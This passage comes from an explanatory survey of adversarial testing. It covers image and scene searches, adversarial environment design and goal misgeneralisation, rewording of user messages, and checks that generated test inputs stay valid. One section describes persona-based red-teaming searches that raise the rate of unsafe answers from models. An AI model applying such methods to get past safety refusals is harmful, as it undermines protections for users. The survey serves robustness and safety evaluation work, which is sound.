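| BMW prototype | 66.5% | 37.2% | 20.8% | 5.7% |
| BMW prototype, cheaper version | 61.7% | 30.0% | 14.2% | 2.3% |

The search helped most in finding serious failures, which random scenes seldom produced. Sorokin and Friedl also rebuilt 53 of the scenes in a real car, with a doll as the baby. The cheaper prototype's results on the real and rendered versions agreed for 89% of answers. But this figure includes every question the prototype got right both times, so it could be high even if many of the failures did not recur in the real car.

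A renderer guarantees that the label correctly describes the scene, but the labeled feature may not be visible in the image. For example, a suitcase may be hidden behind the front seats, or the crack in a kettle may face the wall. Renderings also look artificial. Sorokin and Friedl tried to make theirs more realistic with image-editing models, but left these models out of the system because they sometimes moved the driver's arms or changed the camera position.

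### Searching the internal code of an image generator

A renderer also needs a 3D model of everything in the scene. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reduces this need by searching for harmful 3D changes starting from single photographs. An older approach uses a neural network trained to produce images instead of explicit 3D variables. The network's input is a latent code, a list of random numbers that determines the details of the picture.

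Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, trained such a generator to draw an image $g(z,y)$ from a code $z$ and a requested label $y$. To get a picture of a 3 that a classifier reads as an 8, they would request a 3 and search for the code that minimises

$$-\log f(y_t\mid g(z,y_s))\;+\;\frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\}\;-\;\lambda_2\log c(y_s\mid g(z,y_s)).$$

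Here $y_s$ is the requested digit, $y_t$ is the wrong answer, $f$ is the probability that the attacked classifier assigns, $c$ is the probability from a second classifier, $m$ is the length of the code, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights. The first term falls as the attacked classifier becomes more confident in the wrong answer. The middle term penalises any number that moves more than $\epsilon$ from its random starting value $z_i^0$. Without it, every search for a given digit might end at the same picture. The last term keeps the second classifier's prediction matched to the requested digit.

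The label therefore depends on the generator producing an image of the intended class, and on the second classifier not sharing the first one's weaknesses. Song and colleagues only hypothesised that the two classifiers would be fairly independent, so they also asked five people to label each image and took the majority answer.

Song and colleagues tested the attack on a classifier with a certified defence. The defence came with a proof that attacks changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), could succeed on no more than 5.8% of the handwritten digits. They generated 1,000 images of each digit that the classifier misread, and for 88.8% of these images, a majority of the people judging them agreed that they showed the requested digit. The proof is still correct because it covers only small changes to existing images, and these images were new.

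More recent attacks use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. *ScoreAdv* (2025) describes an attack that uses the target model's gradient at every step to push the picture towards a wrong answer. *NatADiff* (2025) warns that adding a classifier's gradient directly may produce the same kind of small perturbation as an ordinary pixel attack, which can undo the benefit of a realistic generator. Its method tries to imitate the natural images that classifiers get wrong. The resulting images fooled the target model about as often as those from the best existing attacks, and they fooled other models much more often. This is some evidence that the images are hard to classify because of the picture itself rather than one model's quirks.

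### Changing photographs through text

A latent code has no obvious meaning, so a developer can't easily edit it to make a kitchen darker. Text makes such changes easier to specify. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) used one model to caption a photograph and a language model to change one thing in the caption: the subject, another object, the background, an adjective or the style. A diffusion model then edited the photograph to fit the new caption while keeping the rest as it was. In one case, schnauzers replaced the huskies pulling a dog sled, and a classifier that had recognised the sled no longer did.

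A filter rejects edits that are too close in meaning to the correct label, since these might replace the labelled object and make the label wrong. It can miss edits that remove the object indirectly. For example, when the label was "space bar", changing a typewriter into a stapler also removed the space bar.

Prabhu and colleagues edited images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, choosing 15 categories in which classifiers tend to rely on the surroundings. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, scored 79.86% on the originals and 74.01% on the edited versions. It also scored 79.86% on copies that the diffusion model reconstructed without editing, so reconstruction did not cause the drop. The method has no adversarial objective, because it keeps every edit that passes the checks whether or not the classifier fails. The six-point drop is therefore easier to interpret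 as the average effect of such edits.

Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *ImageNet-D*, produced a much larger drop in accuracy by selecting pictures that models misread. They generated new pictures from prompts such as "a backpack in the wheat field", combining 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, recognised about 94% to 96% of the objects, compared with 75% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so unusual backgrounds alone were not hard for it. Zhang and colleagues then kept only pictures that four models all misread, and had people check the labels. On the remaining 4,835 pictures, ResNet-101, which had played no part in the selection, scored 13%, down from 68% on ImageNet. This is evidence that the models share weaknesses, but not of how often a backpack in a wheat field causes an error.

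Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, combined text changes with a step-by-step search. Each round works as follows:

1. A language model proposes ten changes to a caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly".
2. A second language model rejects captions that it finds too improbable as text.
3. An image generator draws the remaining captions from scratch.
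4. An object detector rejects pictures in which it can't find a dragonfly.
5. The program keeps the picture with the highest loss on a fairly weak classifier, and the next round adds to its caption.

Average accuracy across four classifiers was 77.0% after one round, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. Generated pictures without added details lowered accuracy by no more than 1%, so the classifiers were not failing just because the images were synthetic. Some additions were hard for many models. When Sivakumar and colleagues guided the search with each of six classifiers, it often selected a hot-air balloon, which also lowered the accuracy of three other models by 11.9 percentage points.

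Two of the checks are weaker than they appear. The text filter only measures whether a caption is fluent, so it can allow scenes that could not exist. In one, a dragonfly was on a porcelain teacup surrounded by tiny orbiting planets. If the detector wrongly reports a dragonfly in a picture that has none, the classifier will probably have a high loss on that picture, so the search will tend to keep it.

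### Designing environments for an agent

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and an attack can change the environment it acts in. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this could be useful. Without using an adversarial search, the researchers changed the layout, lighting, camera position and other features of simulated robot tasks, and found that models with high benchmark scores were brittle.

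Adversarial environment design makes such changes during training. A program called the adversary proposes levels, which are versions of the environment, such as mazes with different layouts. After the agent trains on these levels, the adversary searches for levels that suit its objective against the improved agent.

The obvious objective is to make the agent score badly, but the adversary can achieve this by proposing levels that nobody could solve. Regret avoids the problem. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define it for an agent's policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions) on a level $\ell$ as

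$$G(\pi;\ell)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\ell)-V(\pi;\ell),$$

where $V$ is the expected score. It is the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own. Consider a mouse that has to find cheese in three invented levels:

| Level | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Maze with a long detour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cheese sealed behind walls | 0 | 0 | 0 |

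An adversary that minimizes the mouse's score picks the sealed cheese, where the mouse scores 0 whatever it does and so learns nothing. If the adversary maximizes regret instead, it picks the detour, where the mouse has the most to gain. If training raises the mouse's score on the detour to 0.75, the regret there falls to 0.05, and the adversary moves on to the corridor, where the regret is still 0.1.

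The best achievable score is usually unknown, so regret has to be estimated. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a method that trains a second agent on the same levels and uses the difference between the two agents' scores as the estimate. If the second mouse scored 0.5 on the detour, the estimated regret would be 0.3, half the true value. Another common estimate uses the agent's own best past score. If our mouse has never scored more than 0.2 on the detour, its estimated regret there is zero, the same as for the sealed cheese.

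Estimating regret accurately is still an open problem. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found that existing estimates miss challenging levels. Their new estimate did better, especially in large environments when combined with more frequent feedback to the level generator. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead uses learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves only some of the time. This excludes impossible levels, but it also gives no credit to solvable levels that the agent has never solved. Whatever the objective, the training data keep changing because the agent and the adversary respond to each other, which *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) identifies as a source of unstable learning.

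### Using regret against goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In the main example from Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a mouse is trained to reach cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, and still run there skilfully when the cheese is elsewhere. The corner is like a spurious feature, except that the agent's goal depends on it.

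Ordinary training barely penalises this mistake. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 from its average score. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average may well leave the mistake in place. An adversary that maximises regret would repeatedly propose those rare levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues turn this into a guarantee for minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose largest regret on any level is as small as possible. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle play every level perfectly, so the smallest possible largest regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, so its average regret is also at most $\varepsilon$ on any new mixture of levels, even if those levels were rare in training.

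The experiments used small grid mazes. With ordinary training on random levels, the mouse learnt the right goal only when about 10% of levels had the cheese away from the corner. All the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of levels did. The strongest method made new levels by editing existing ones and used the exact best possible score for each level. It performed well in all three environments tested, even when only one training level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals.

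The results were less reliable without the exact scores. In an environment where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the same level-editing method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from the agent's past scores. The levels that mattered had few chests, so the mouse seldom got a high score there by chance, and the regret estimates were too low.

The guarantee also depends on how the developer designs the environment. The adversary must be able to produce levels with the cheese away from the corner, and the reward function must be correct in those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. If so, the adversary could concentrate training on levels that reward the wrong behaviour.

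## How can attack methods imitate the variety of people who use a language model?

A renderer comes with a ready-made list of settings, such as camera height and brightness, but nobody has a complete list of the ways in which people write. A developer has to decide which differences between messages matter and then find a program that can produce them. Suppose the plain request is "I want a refund for my kettle. It leaks." Real customers might depart from it in at least seven ways:

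| What varies | Example |
|---|---|
| Typing errors | I want a refubd for my kettle. It leaks. |
| Punctuation and capitals | i want a refund for my kettle it leaks |
| Dialect | Ah want ma money back fur the kettle. It's leakin. |
| Register (level of formality) | I should be grateful if you would reimburse me for the kettle, which leaks. |
| Language | Ich möchte mein Geld für den Wasserkocher zurück. Er ist undicht. |
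| Missing context | It leaks. Please sort it out. |
| Order of information | It leaks, my kettle, so I want a refund. |

Six of these changes don't affect the right answer. But the message with missing context could come from someone who wants a replacement, so the assistant ought to ask, and anyone using a generator that deletes details has to check whether the label still applies. *How User Framing Affects Medical AI Reliability* reports that every model tested became less accurate when medical questions left out essential information, especially examination findings and test results.

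*perturber* (Tran, 2026), an open-source tool from IBM, offers 68 text changes in 11 families, from typing errors and layout changes to paraphrases and reordered premises. Each call applies one named change. The rule-based changes always give the same output for the same input and settings, so two research groups can test exactly the same change.

### Typing errors

The simplest generators make changes without consulting the model under test. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, built one from the keyboard layouts of 12 languages. It works as follows:

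1. Multiply the number of words by a chosen error rate and round the result. This gives the number of errors.
2. Pick a word, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length, because long words attract more errors.
3. Pick a letter in that word, favouring the middle and the end.
4. Replace the letter with a neighbouring key, add a letter after it, delete it, or swap it with the letter beside it.
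5. Halve the word's weight, and repeat from the second step until the text has enough errors.

For "I want a refund for my kettle", the square roots of the word lengths add up to about 12.0. "Refund" contributes 2.45, so it has a 20% chance of being selected, while "a" has an 8% chance. At an error rate of 10%, seven words give 0.7 errors, which rounds to one.

The program swaps two letters only if a trained typist would type them with different hands. It can turn "want" into "wnat" but not "refund" into "erfund", because the left hand types both "r" and "e". It also doesn't change numbers, since a different price or date could change the right answer.

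Volunteers and paid participants judged whether the errors looked natural. In English, they accepted an average of 10.0 of 15 sentences as natural, compared with 4.8 for a simpler program that ignored the keyboard. The simpler program scored higher only in Arabic, where the difference was not significant.

Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with about 1 to 13 billion parameters. At an error rate of 10%, the Qwen models' score on reading comprehension fell from just over 50% to about 45%, but they remained almost as good at judging whether one sentence follows from another. Scores on school mathematics fell further, from about 40% to 27%, but at an error rate of 70%, and few users make that many typing errors. The effect also varied by language, and a test in English alone would have missed most of the damage. At the 10% rate, the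 Gemma models' average score fell by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, but rose by 2.0% in English.

Zhao and colleagues also inserted errors that people had made, taken from Wikipedia's edit history. On mathematics, at the 70% rate, one Gemma model scored 38.8% with keyboard errors, 16.4% with Wikipedia errors and 12.0% with the simpler program's errors. The model did best on keyboard errors in 12 of 15 comparisons, although the paper describes their effect as generally lying between those of the other two types. The keyboard-error generator may therefore understate the harm that real errors do. However, some of the Wikipedia edits replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which would do more harm than a typo.

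Careless typing may reduce a model's accuracy only slightly in a language it handles well. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, omitted apostrophes from French text ("jai" for "j'ai"), removed accents, or replaced letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard. The apostrophe edits changed about 5% of words, and the other two changed about 10%. Six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters lost only 0.63 to 1.79 percentage points of accuracy, although the probabilities they assigned to the possible answers became less reliable.

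### Tone, register and dialect

Rules can also produce some features of a dialect, for example by replacing "didn't" with "didnae" to imitate a Scots speaker. A change of register affects the whole sentence, so it is easier to ask a language model for a more formal version of the message.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) used both rules and a small language model to alter patients' questions and test whether style affected medical advice. The rules inserted typing errors, extra spaces or exclamation marks, or changed all the text to capitals or lower case. The language model swapped or removed signs of the patient's gender, or made the tone uncertain or more dramatic ("colourful"). The researchers gave the messages to four models and recorded whether each model advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test, referral or similar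 resource.

A language model may give two different answers to the same message, so Gourabathina and colleagues subtracted how often the answers changed when they repeated the original. Colourful language changed the advice about managing at home 12.9 percentage points more often than repetition did, typing errors 7.0 points more often, and capitals 5.4. Models also wrongly told patients to manage at home 5.9 points more often when the message used colourful language. With extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male ones.

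Average accuracy on these messages stayed the same even though the advice changed. Tran explains that a change can break some answers and accidentally fix others. In one of Tran's tests, swapping easily confused words left every model's average accuracy almost the same but altered about fifty of each model's answers. The shop should therefore compare overall scores and also count how many individual decisions change when it rewords its test messages.

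A model that rewrites a message may alter its facts along with its tone. A dramatic description of a headache, for example, might sound like an emergency, which would call for different advice. In a follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten physicians to judge the altered messages too, with no physician seeing two versions of the same case. On unaltered cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.5% for individual physicians. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points.

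The team then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation was the same for both versions. In these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points across four kinds of rewriting, and the five models tested lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points. The physicians' accuracy changed by only 0.8 points, but this is weak evidence that people are steadier than models, because the selection had already removed the cases in which their majority recommendation changed.

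The two studies found effects in opposite directions. In the 2025 study, the altered messages led models to recommend less care. In the 2026 study, the models tended to recommend too much care, often more so after a change of tone. The studies tested mostly different models, so the effect of tone probably depends on the model. All of these models are much less capable than the best ones available in late 2026.

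### How sensitive are models to wording in general?

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measured how sensitive models are to changes in the prompt, using several standard tests of subjects including general knowledge, science, logic and mathematics. The changes fell into four groups: changes to words, such as typing errors and extra spaces; padding, such as quotation marks or blank lines around the question; added context, such as an emotional phrase; and paraphrases by a language model. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost under the most harmful change in a group, averaged over six multiple-choice tests.

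| Model | Words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5. The other models may handle rewording well, but Romanou and colleagues suggest instead that the paraphrasing model standardises the language, which makes the questions easier. If they are right, a thousand automatic paraphrases of a refund request could all be tidier than what customers write.

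GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, and stronger models have since replaced both commercial models, so current systems may lose fewer points. But reasoning alone may not solve the problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step before answering, its average loss under three changes to words fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Combined changes can reduce accuracy much more than single changes. In tests on one small Qwen model, some pairs of changes lowered accuracy by up to 45%, and the order of the changes affected the result. Someone writing in a hurry may well make typing errors, leave out punctuation and put the request last in one message.

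Romanou and colleagues also separate hard questions from unstable answers. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if the model is right on version $j$ of question $i$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y)=\operatorname{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_j[Y_{ij}]\big)+\mathbb{E}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_j(Y_{ij})\big].$$

The first term measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and the second measures how much the answers change between versions of one question. Suppose the shop's assistant recognises all four versions of one refund request but only two of the four versions of another. The average scores are 1 and 0.5, so the first term, their variance, is 0.0625. The variance between versions is 0 for the first request and 0.25 for the second, so the second term, the average of these, is 0.125. The total variance is 0.1875, and two thirds of it comes from wording.

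Wording accounted for about half the variance in most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits, because the team ran each version only once and could not separate the effect of wording from a model's own randomness. Even so, a single kind of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases.

### Searching for the worst rewording

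None of these generators takes account of whether the model fails. A search does, and it needs one score for failure and another for closeness of meaning. Write $x_0$ for the original message, $f(x')$ for the assistant's probability of missing the request in a new version $x'$, and $s(x_0,x')$ for how close the two are in meaning, from 0 to 1. The search looks for

$$\max_{x'} f(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x_0,x')\ge 0.8.$$

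In an invented example, the search starts with "I want a refund for my kettle", which the assistant has a 2% chance of missing. In each round, a language model proposes three new versions, and the search carries the best valid one into the next round.

| Round | Proposed message | Chance of a miss | Closeness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I wnat a refund for my kettle | 3% | 0.99 | Drop |
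| 1 | I'd like my money back for the kettle | 15% | 0.96 | Keep |
| 1 | I want to admire my kettle | 97% | 0.20 | Reject |
| 2 | I'd like my mony back for the kettle | 18% | 0.95 | Drop |
| 2 | The kettle's no good, so I'd like my money back | 41% | 0.90 | Keep |
| 2 | I'd like to get my money's worth from the kettle | 90% | 0.45 | Reject |
| 3 | The kettle's no good, so I'd like my mony back | 44% | 0.89 | Drop |
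| 3 | The kettle's no good. Can you put the money back on my card? | 63% | 0.87 | Keep |
| 3 | The kettle's no good. Can I pay by card? | 95% | 0.15 | Reject |

The search stops after the third round because the assistant now misses the request more than half the time. The result is a sentence that a customer could easily write, and the assistant may have treated it as a question about payment because of the words "on my card".

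Without the limit on closeness, a search that simply added the two scores would rank "I want to admire my kettle" (0.97 + 0.20 = 1.17) above the valid request for money back (0.15 + 0.96 = 1.11) in the first round. The search also has to compare every version with the original message. If it compared each version only with the one before, the meaning could drift a little in each round until the message was no longer a refund request.

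A program has to compute the closeness score. Tran uses a language model to judge whether two texts mean the same thing, and separately counts how many characters changed. The count is a check on the model's judgment because it shows when two texts are almost identical, and the model will naturally judge such texts to have the same meaning. The count can't replace the model, because a good paraphrase may change every word.

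### Random changes and chosen changes

A test with random rewordings estimates how often the assistant fails, if each rewording is about as common in the test as among customers. The result of a search for failures also depends on how many rewordings it tries. If each rewording independently has a 3% chance of causing a failure, 20 attempts will find one for 46% of requests, since $1-0.97^{20}\approx0.46$, and 100 attempts will find one for 95%. A worst-case score therefore means little unless the number of attempts is known. Still, Romanou and colleagues cite an argument by Cao and colleagues that a model's worst score across equivalent prompts is more informative than its average, because it gives a lower limit on what the model can do.

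Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how much more damage a chosen replacement token (a word or piece of a word) does than a random one. They picked random positions in each of 300 Wikipedia passages. At each position, the attack used the model's gradient to list the 50 replacement tokens that looked most harmful, tried them all, and kept the one that most increased the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each next token. For comparison, the researchers put random tokens in the same positions.

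| Model | 5% of tokens, random | 5%, chosen | 30%, random | 30%, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.81 | 5.38 | 8.52 | 11.03 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.29 | 4.89 | 8.29 | 10.34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.92 | 4.48 | 8.61 | 9.80 |

GPT-2's loss on the unaltered text was 3.92. At the 5% rate, random tokens raised it by 0.89 and chosen tokens by 1.46, about 1.6 times as much. Chosen tokens raised the loss more than random ones in all six models at both rates. But the models are tiny and old, and neither method tried to preserve the meaning of the text. Choosing among valid rewordings, rather than picking them at random, might make a larger or smaller difference.

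The same experiments show why error rates from different generators are hard to compare. Keyboard errors at a 5% rate raised GPT-2's loss to 5.91, higher than the loss from the gradient attack at 5%. However, the keyboard rate applies to each character, while the attack's rate applies to each token. If each letter has a 5% chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing an error.

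### Covering a grid of styles and topics

A search for the highest score tends to find the same weakness repeatedly. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacking model trained only to maximise its score can end up producing the same successful prompt almost every time. The shop would then learn only that its assistant misreads "put the money back on my card".

Quality-diversity search avoids this by keeping the best message in each cell of a grid. The shop's grid might have writing styles as rows and reasons for a refund as columns, with each cell storing one message and the assistant's chance of missing it:

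| | Faulty | Arrived late | Unwanted gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Formal | 62% | 40% | 30% |
| Scots | 55% | 81% | empty |

In each step, the program takes a stored message, uses a language model to rewrite it for a particular cell, and tests the result. It adds the new message to the grid if the cell is empty or if the new message has a higher chance of a miss than the one already there. For example, it would discard a Scots complaint about a late kettle with a 70% chance of a miss, because that cell already holds one at 81%. But it would add a badly typed message about an unwanted gift with only a 12% chance, because the one in that cell is at 8%. The search therefore keeps working on areas where the assistant is fairly reliable.

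The grid doesn't measure how common each kind of message is, so a shop with few Scottish customers would have to weight the cells before using them to estimate its overall failure rate. The search can also miss variation that has no row or column, such as the order of information. Kwon and colleagues write that these methods often fail to find strong attacks because they rely on a fixed language model to follow the rewriting instructions.

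Their alternative trains the attacking model to produce each prompt with probability proportional to its score, so that a prompt scoring 0.6 appears twice as often as one scoring 0.3. It found 134 distinct successful prompts, compared with 17 for an earlier method of the same type. The scoring model sometimes gave gibberish moderate scores by mistake, so to keep the attacker from drifting into it, they added a filter that gives a prompt no credit if its least likely tokens are too improbable. The filter suits a search for fluent attacks, but a shop that used it might lose the misspelt and Scots messages it was trying to imitate.

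### Writing as a particular customer

A grid treats style and topic as separate choices, but in real people they are related. A persona is a short description of an imagined person, such as "a retired bus driver from Glasgow who bought the kettle for his daughter and dislikes typing". A language model that rewrites a message as this persona would write it has to choose the vocabulary, tone and circumstances together.

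*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) added personas to RainbowPlus, a quality-diversity search for red teaming. Some personas were everyday users, described by details such as age, job, family and religion, and others were expert red-teamers with a professional background and a motive. Four personas were written by hand. In other runs, a language model invented a new persona for a prompt, and a judge scored how well the persona suited that prompt. The program kept the new persona if it scored at least as well as the current one.

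Deng and colleagues started from up to 150 requests that a model should refuse and counted an attack as successful if the model gave an unsafe answer. The shop would count missed refunds instead. They averaged the results over six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. Their diversity score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when the prompts share fewer words.

| Search | Attack success rate | Diversity |
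|---|---|---|
| No persona | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One expert persona (a historical revisionist) | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Generated expert personas | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| One everyday persona (a yoga instructor) | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Generated everyday personas | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The expert personas made attacks more successful. The generated everyday personas barely changed the success rate but made the prompts most varied. Deng and colleagues think a stated motive helps an attack succeed, whereas details of someone's daily life mainly change the vocabulary and setting. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) likewise found that personas mainly increased the number of successful prompts per goal, while explicit attack strategies mainly raised the success rate. Everyday personas are the better choice for the shop, even though a red team judged only on successful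 attacks might discard them.

But prompts can vary in wording without reflecting a variety of people. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their personas can be stereotypical. One of the phrases most typical of successful prompts from their "stay-at-home mom" persona was "mom discreetly", which suggests that the language model was describing her instead of writing as she would. A mother asking for a refund on a leaking kettle would probably not mention that she is a mother. People can supply some of the missing detail. When Deng and colleagues invited 11 practitioners to write personas, ten of them based at least one on their own lives, including their hobbies.

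## Do the generated inputs keep their meaning and resemble real ones?

A refund request in which the customer announces that she is a mother is odd, but it is still a refund request. Other generated messages go wrong in more serious ways, and finding them takes three separate tests:

| Generated message | Meaningful? | Still a refund request? | About as common among customers as in the test set? |
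|---|---|---|---|
| "Kettle whom the reimburse leaks of" | No | n/a | n/a |
| "I want to admire my kettle" | Yes | No | n/a |
| "As a mother, I discreetly request a refund for my kettle" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "my kettle leaks, can i get a refund" | Yes | Yes | Probably |

Only the last two messages pass the first two tests and so count as valid. Frequency has to be judged across the whole test set, because no single message shows how often customers write that way. The shop needs only one valid message that its assistant misses to prove the assistant has a fault, but it also needs test messages in realistic proportions to estimate how many customers the fault will affect.

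### Why a search for failures collects wrong labels

If "I want to admire my kettle" is labelled "refund request", the program counts a failure whenever the assistant classifies the message correctly. A better assistant will assign a lower probability to "refund request", which makes its loss on that wrong label higher. A search for high loss therefore tends to select mislabelled messages, and this bias grows as the assistant improves.

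Suppose a generator produces 1,000 candidates, of which 5% are invalid and always count as failures. The assistant also fails on 5% of the valid ones. That gives 50 spurious failures and 47.5 real ones, so about half of the apparent failures are spurious. In general, if a share $i$ of the candidates is invalid and the model fails on a share $f$ of the valid ones, the spurious share of the failures is

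$$\frac{i}{i+(1-i)f}.$$

If the shop improves its assistant until it fails on only 1% of valid messages, the spurious share rises to 84%, although the generator hasn't changed.

Searching for the rewording with the highest loss makes invalid inputs more likely. If the search tries 20 rewordings of each request and 5% of rewordings are invalid, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 is invalid, since $1-0.95^{20}\approx0.64$. An invalid rewording will often have the highest loss, in which case the search will return it.

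Exam questions for language models show the same pattern. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, rechecked every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right and found two wrong answer keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, whose compilers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. By contrast, *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) hand-checked questions that a model had written from textbooks and that had not been selected for failure. All 20 biology answers and 18 of the 20 chemistry answers were right. These questions were probably much easier to write correctly, so selection may explain only part of the difference.

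### Human checks of attacked text

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) carried out the best-known check of text attacks in *Adversarial GLUE*. They attacked sentences from five language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and filtered the results automatically. Five people then labelled each remaining sentence, which stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of them chose the original label.

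About 90% of the attacked sentences failed either the automatic filters or the human review. According to the paper's abstract, these sentences either changed their meaning or misled the human readers, but the paper's own breakdown doesn't support this. The automatic filters removed 60–80% of the sentences, mostly for failing to fool two other models or for having more than 15% of their words changed. A sentence can fail either filter and still be valid. People rejected roughly 50–70% of the sentences they read, which is still a very high rate. Of the sentences they read, 30–40% failed because the readers disagreed and another 20–30% because the label had changed.

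Typing errors did less damage than synonyms. On the review task, readers' agreement was 0.50 for TextBugger, which inserts typing errors, and 0.20 for TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Filtering cut TextFooler's attack success rate on that task from 95% to 9%.

Newer text attacks still often produce unnatural wording. *LBA* (2026), which introduces an attack limited to very few queries, used GPT-4o to score its own output and that of four earlier attacks. On reviews, the five attacks scored 61–66% for preserved meaning and 28–38% for natural wording. On news articles, three of the earlier attacks scored higher for meaning, at 76–82%, but only 10–14% for natural wording. GPT-4o is an imperfect judge, as it misclassified about one in ten unaltered texts.

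People asked whether two texts mean the same thing may be too lenient, because they can see what the altered text was supposed to say. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), a study of reading comprehension, avoids this by having two people answer a question from the altered passage and a third settle any disagreement. The shop could similarly show its staff only the generated message and ask what the customer wants.

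### Human checks of generated images

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, recruited 220 people to judge images from five generators. They use "valid" in a narrower sense, to mean that a person can confidently assign the image to some category in the task, and they measure separately whether that category is the intended one. They distinguish both properties from realism, since people may easily recognise a dog in a digitally altered image that looks nothing like a photograph.

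The distinction mattered most for photographs of house numbers. People recognised a house number in most of the generated images, but on average only 38% of the recognisable ones still showed the intended digit. Sinvad makes its images by changing the internal code that an image generator turns into a picture. People recognised 90% of its images as house numbers, but only 9% of those kept their label. It had turned the digit 5 into other convincing digits, and when the classifier read these correctly, the program counted the answers as errors.

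A later study, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024), searched the internal codes of several kinds of image generator for failures and had 364 people check the resulting images, with two people judging each one. The table gives the results for a diffusion model with the larger of two step sizes.

| Images | Apparent failures | Both people recognised a category | Intended label kept |
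|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| House numbers | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| Small colour photographs | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| Teddy bears | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizzas | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The house-number classifier had the most apparent failures, but people confirmed only four of them, so counting apparent failures can mislead a developer about which classifier has the most faults. Some of the others may be valid, because the middle column leaves out images on which the two people disagreed. With smaller steps, the number of failures that kept their label rose to 15 for house numbers but fell to 39 for teddy bears. Developers who limit the size of each step therefore still need to look at the images.

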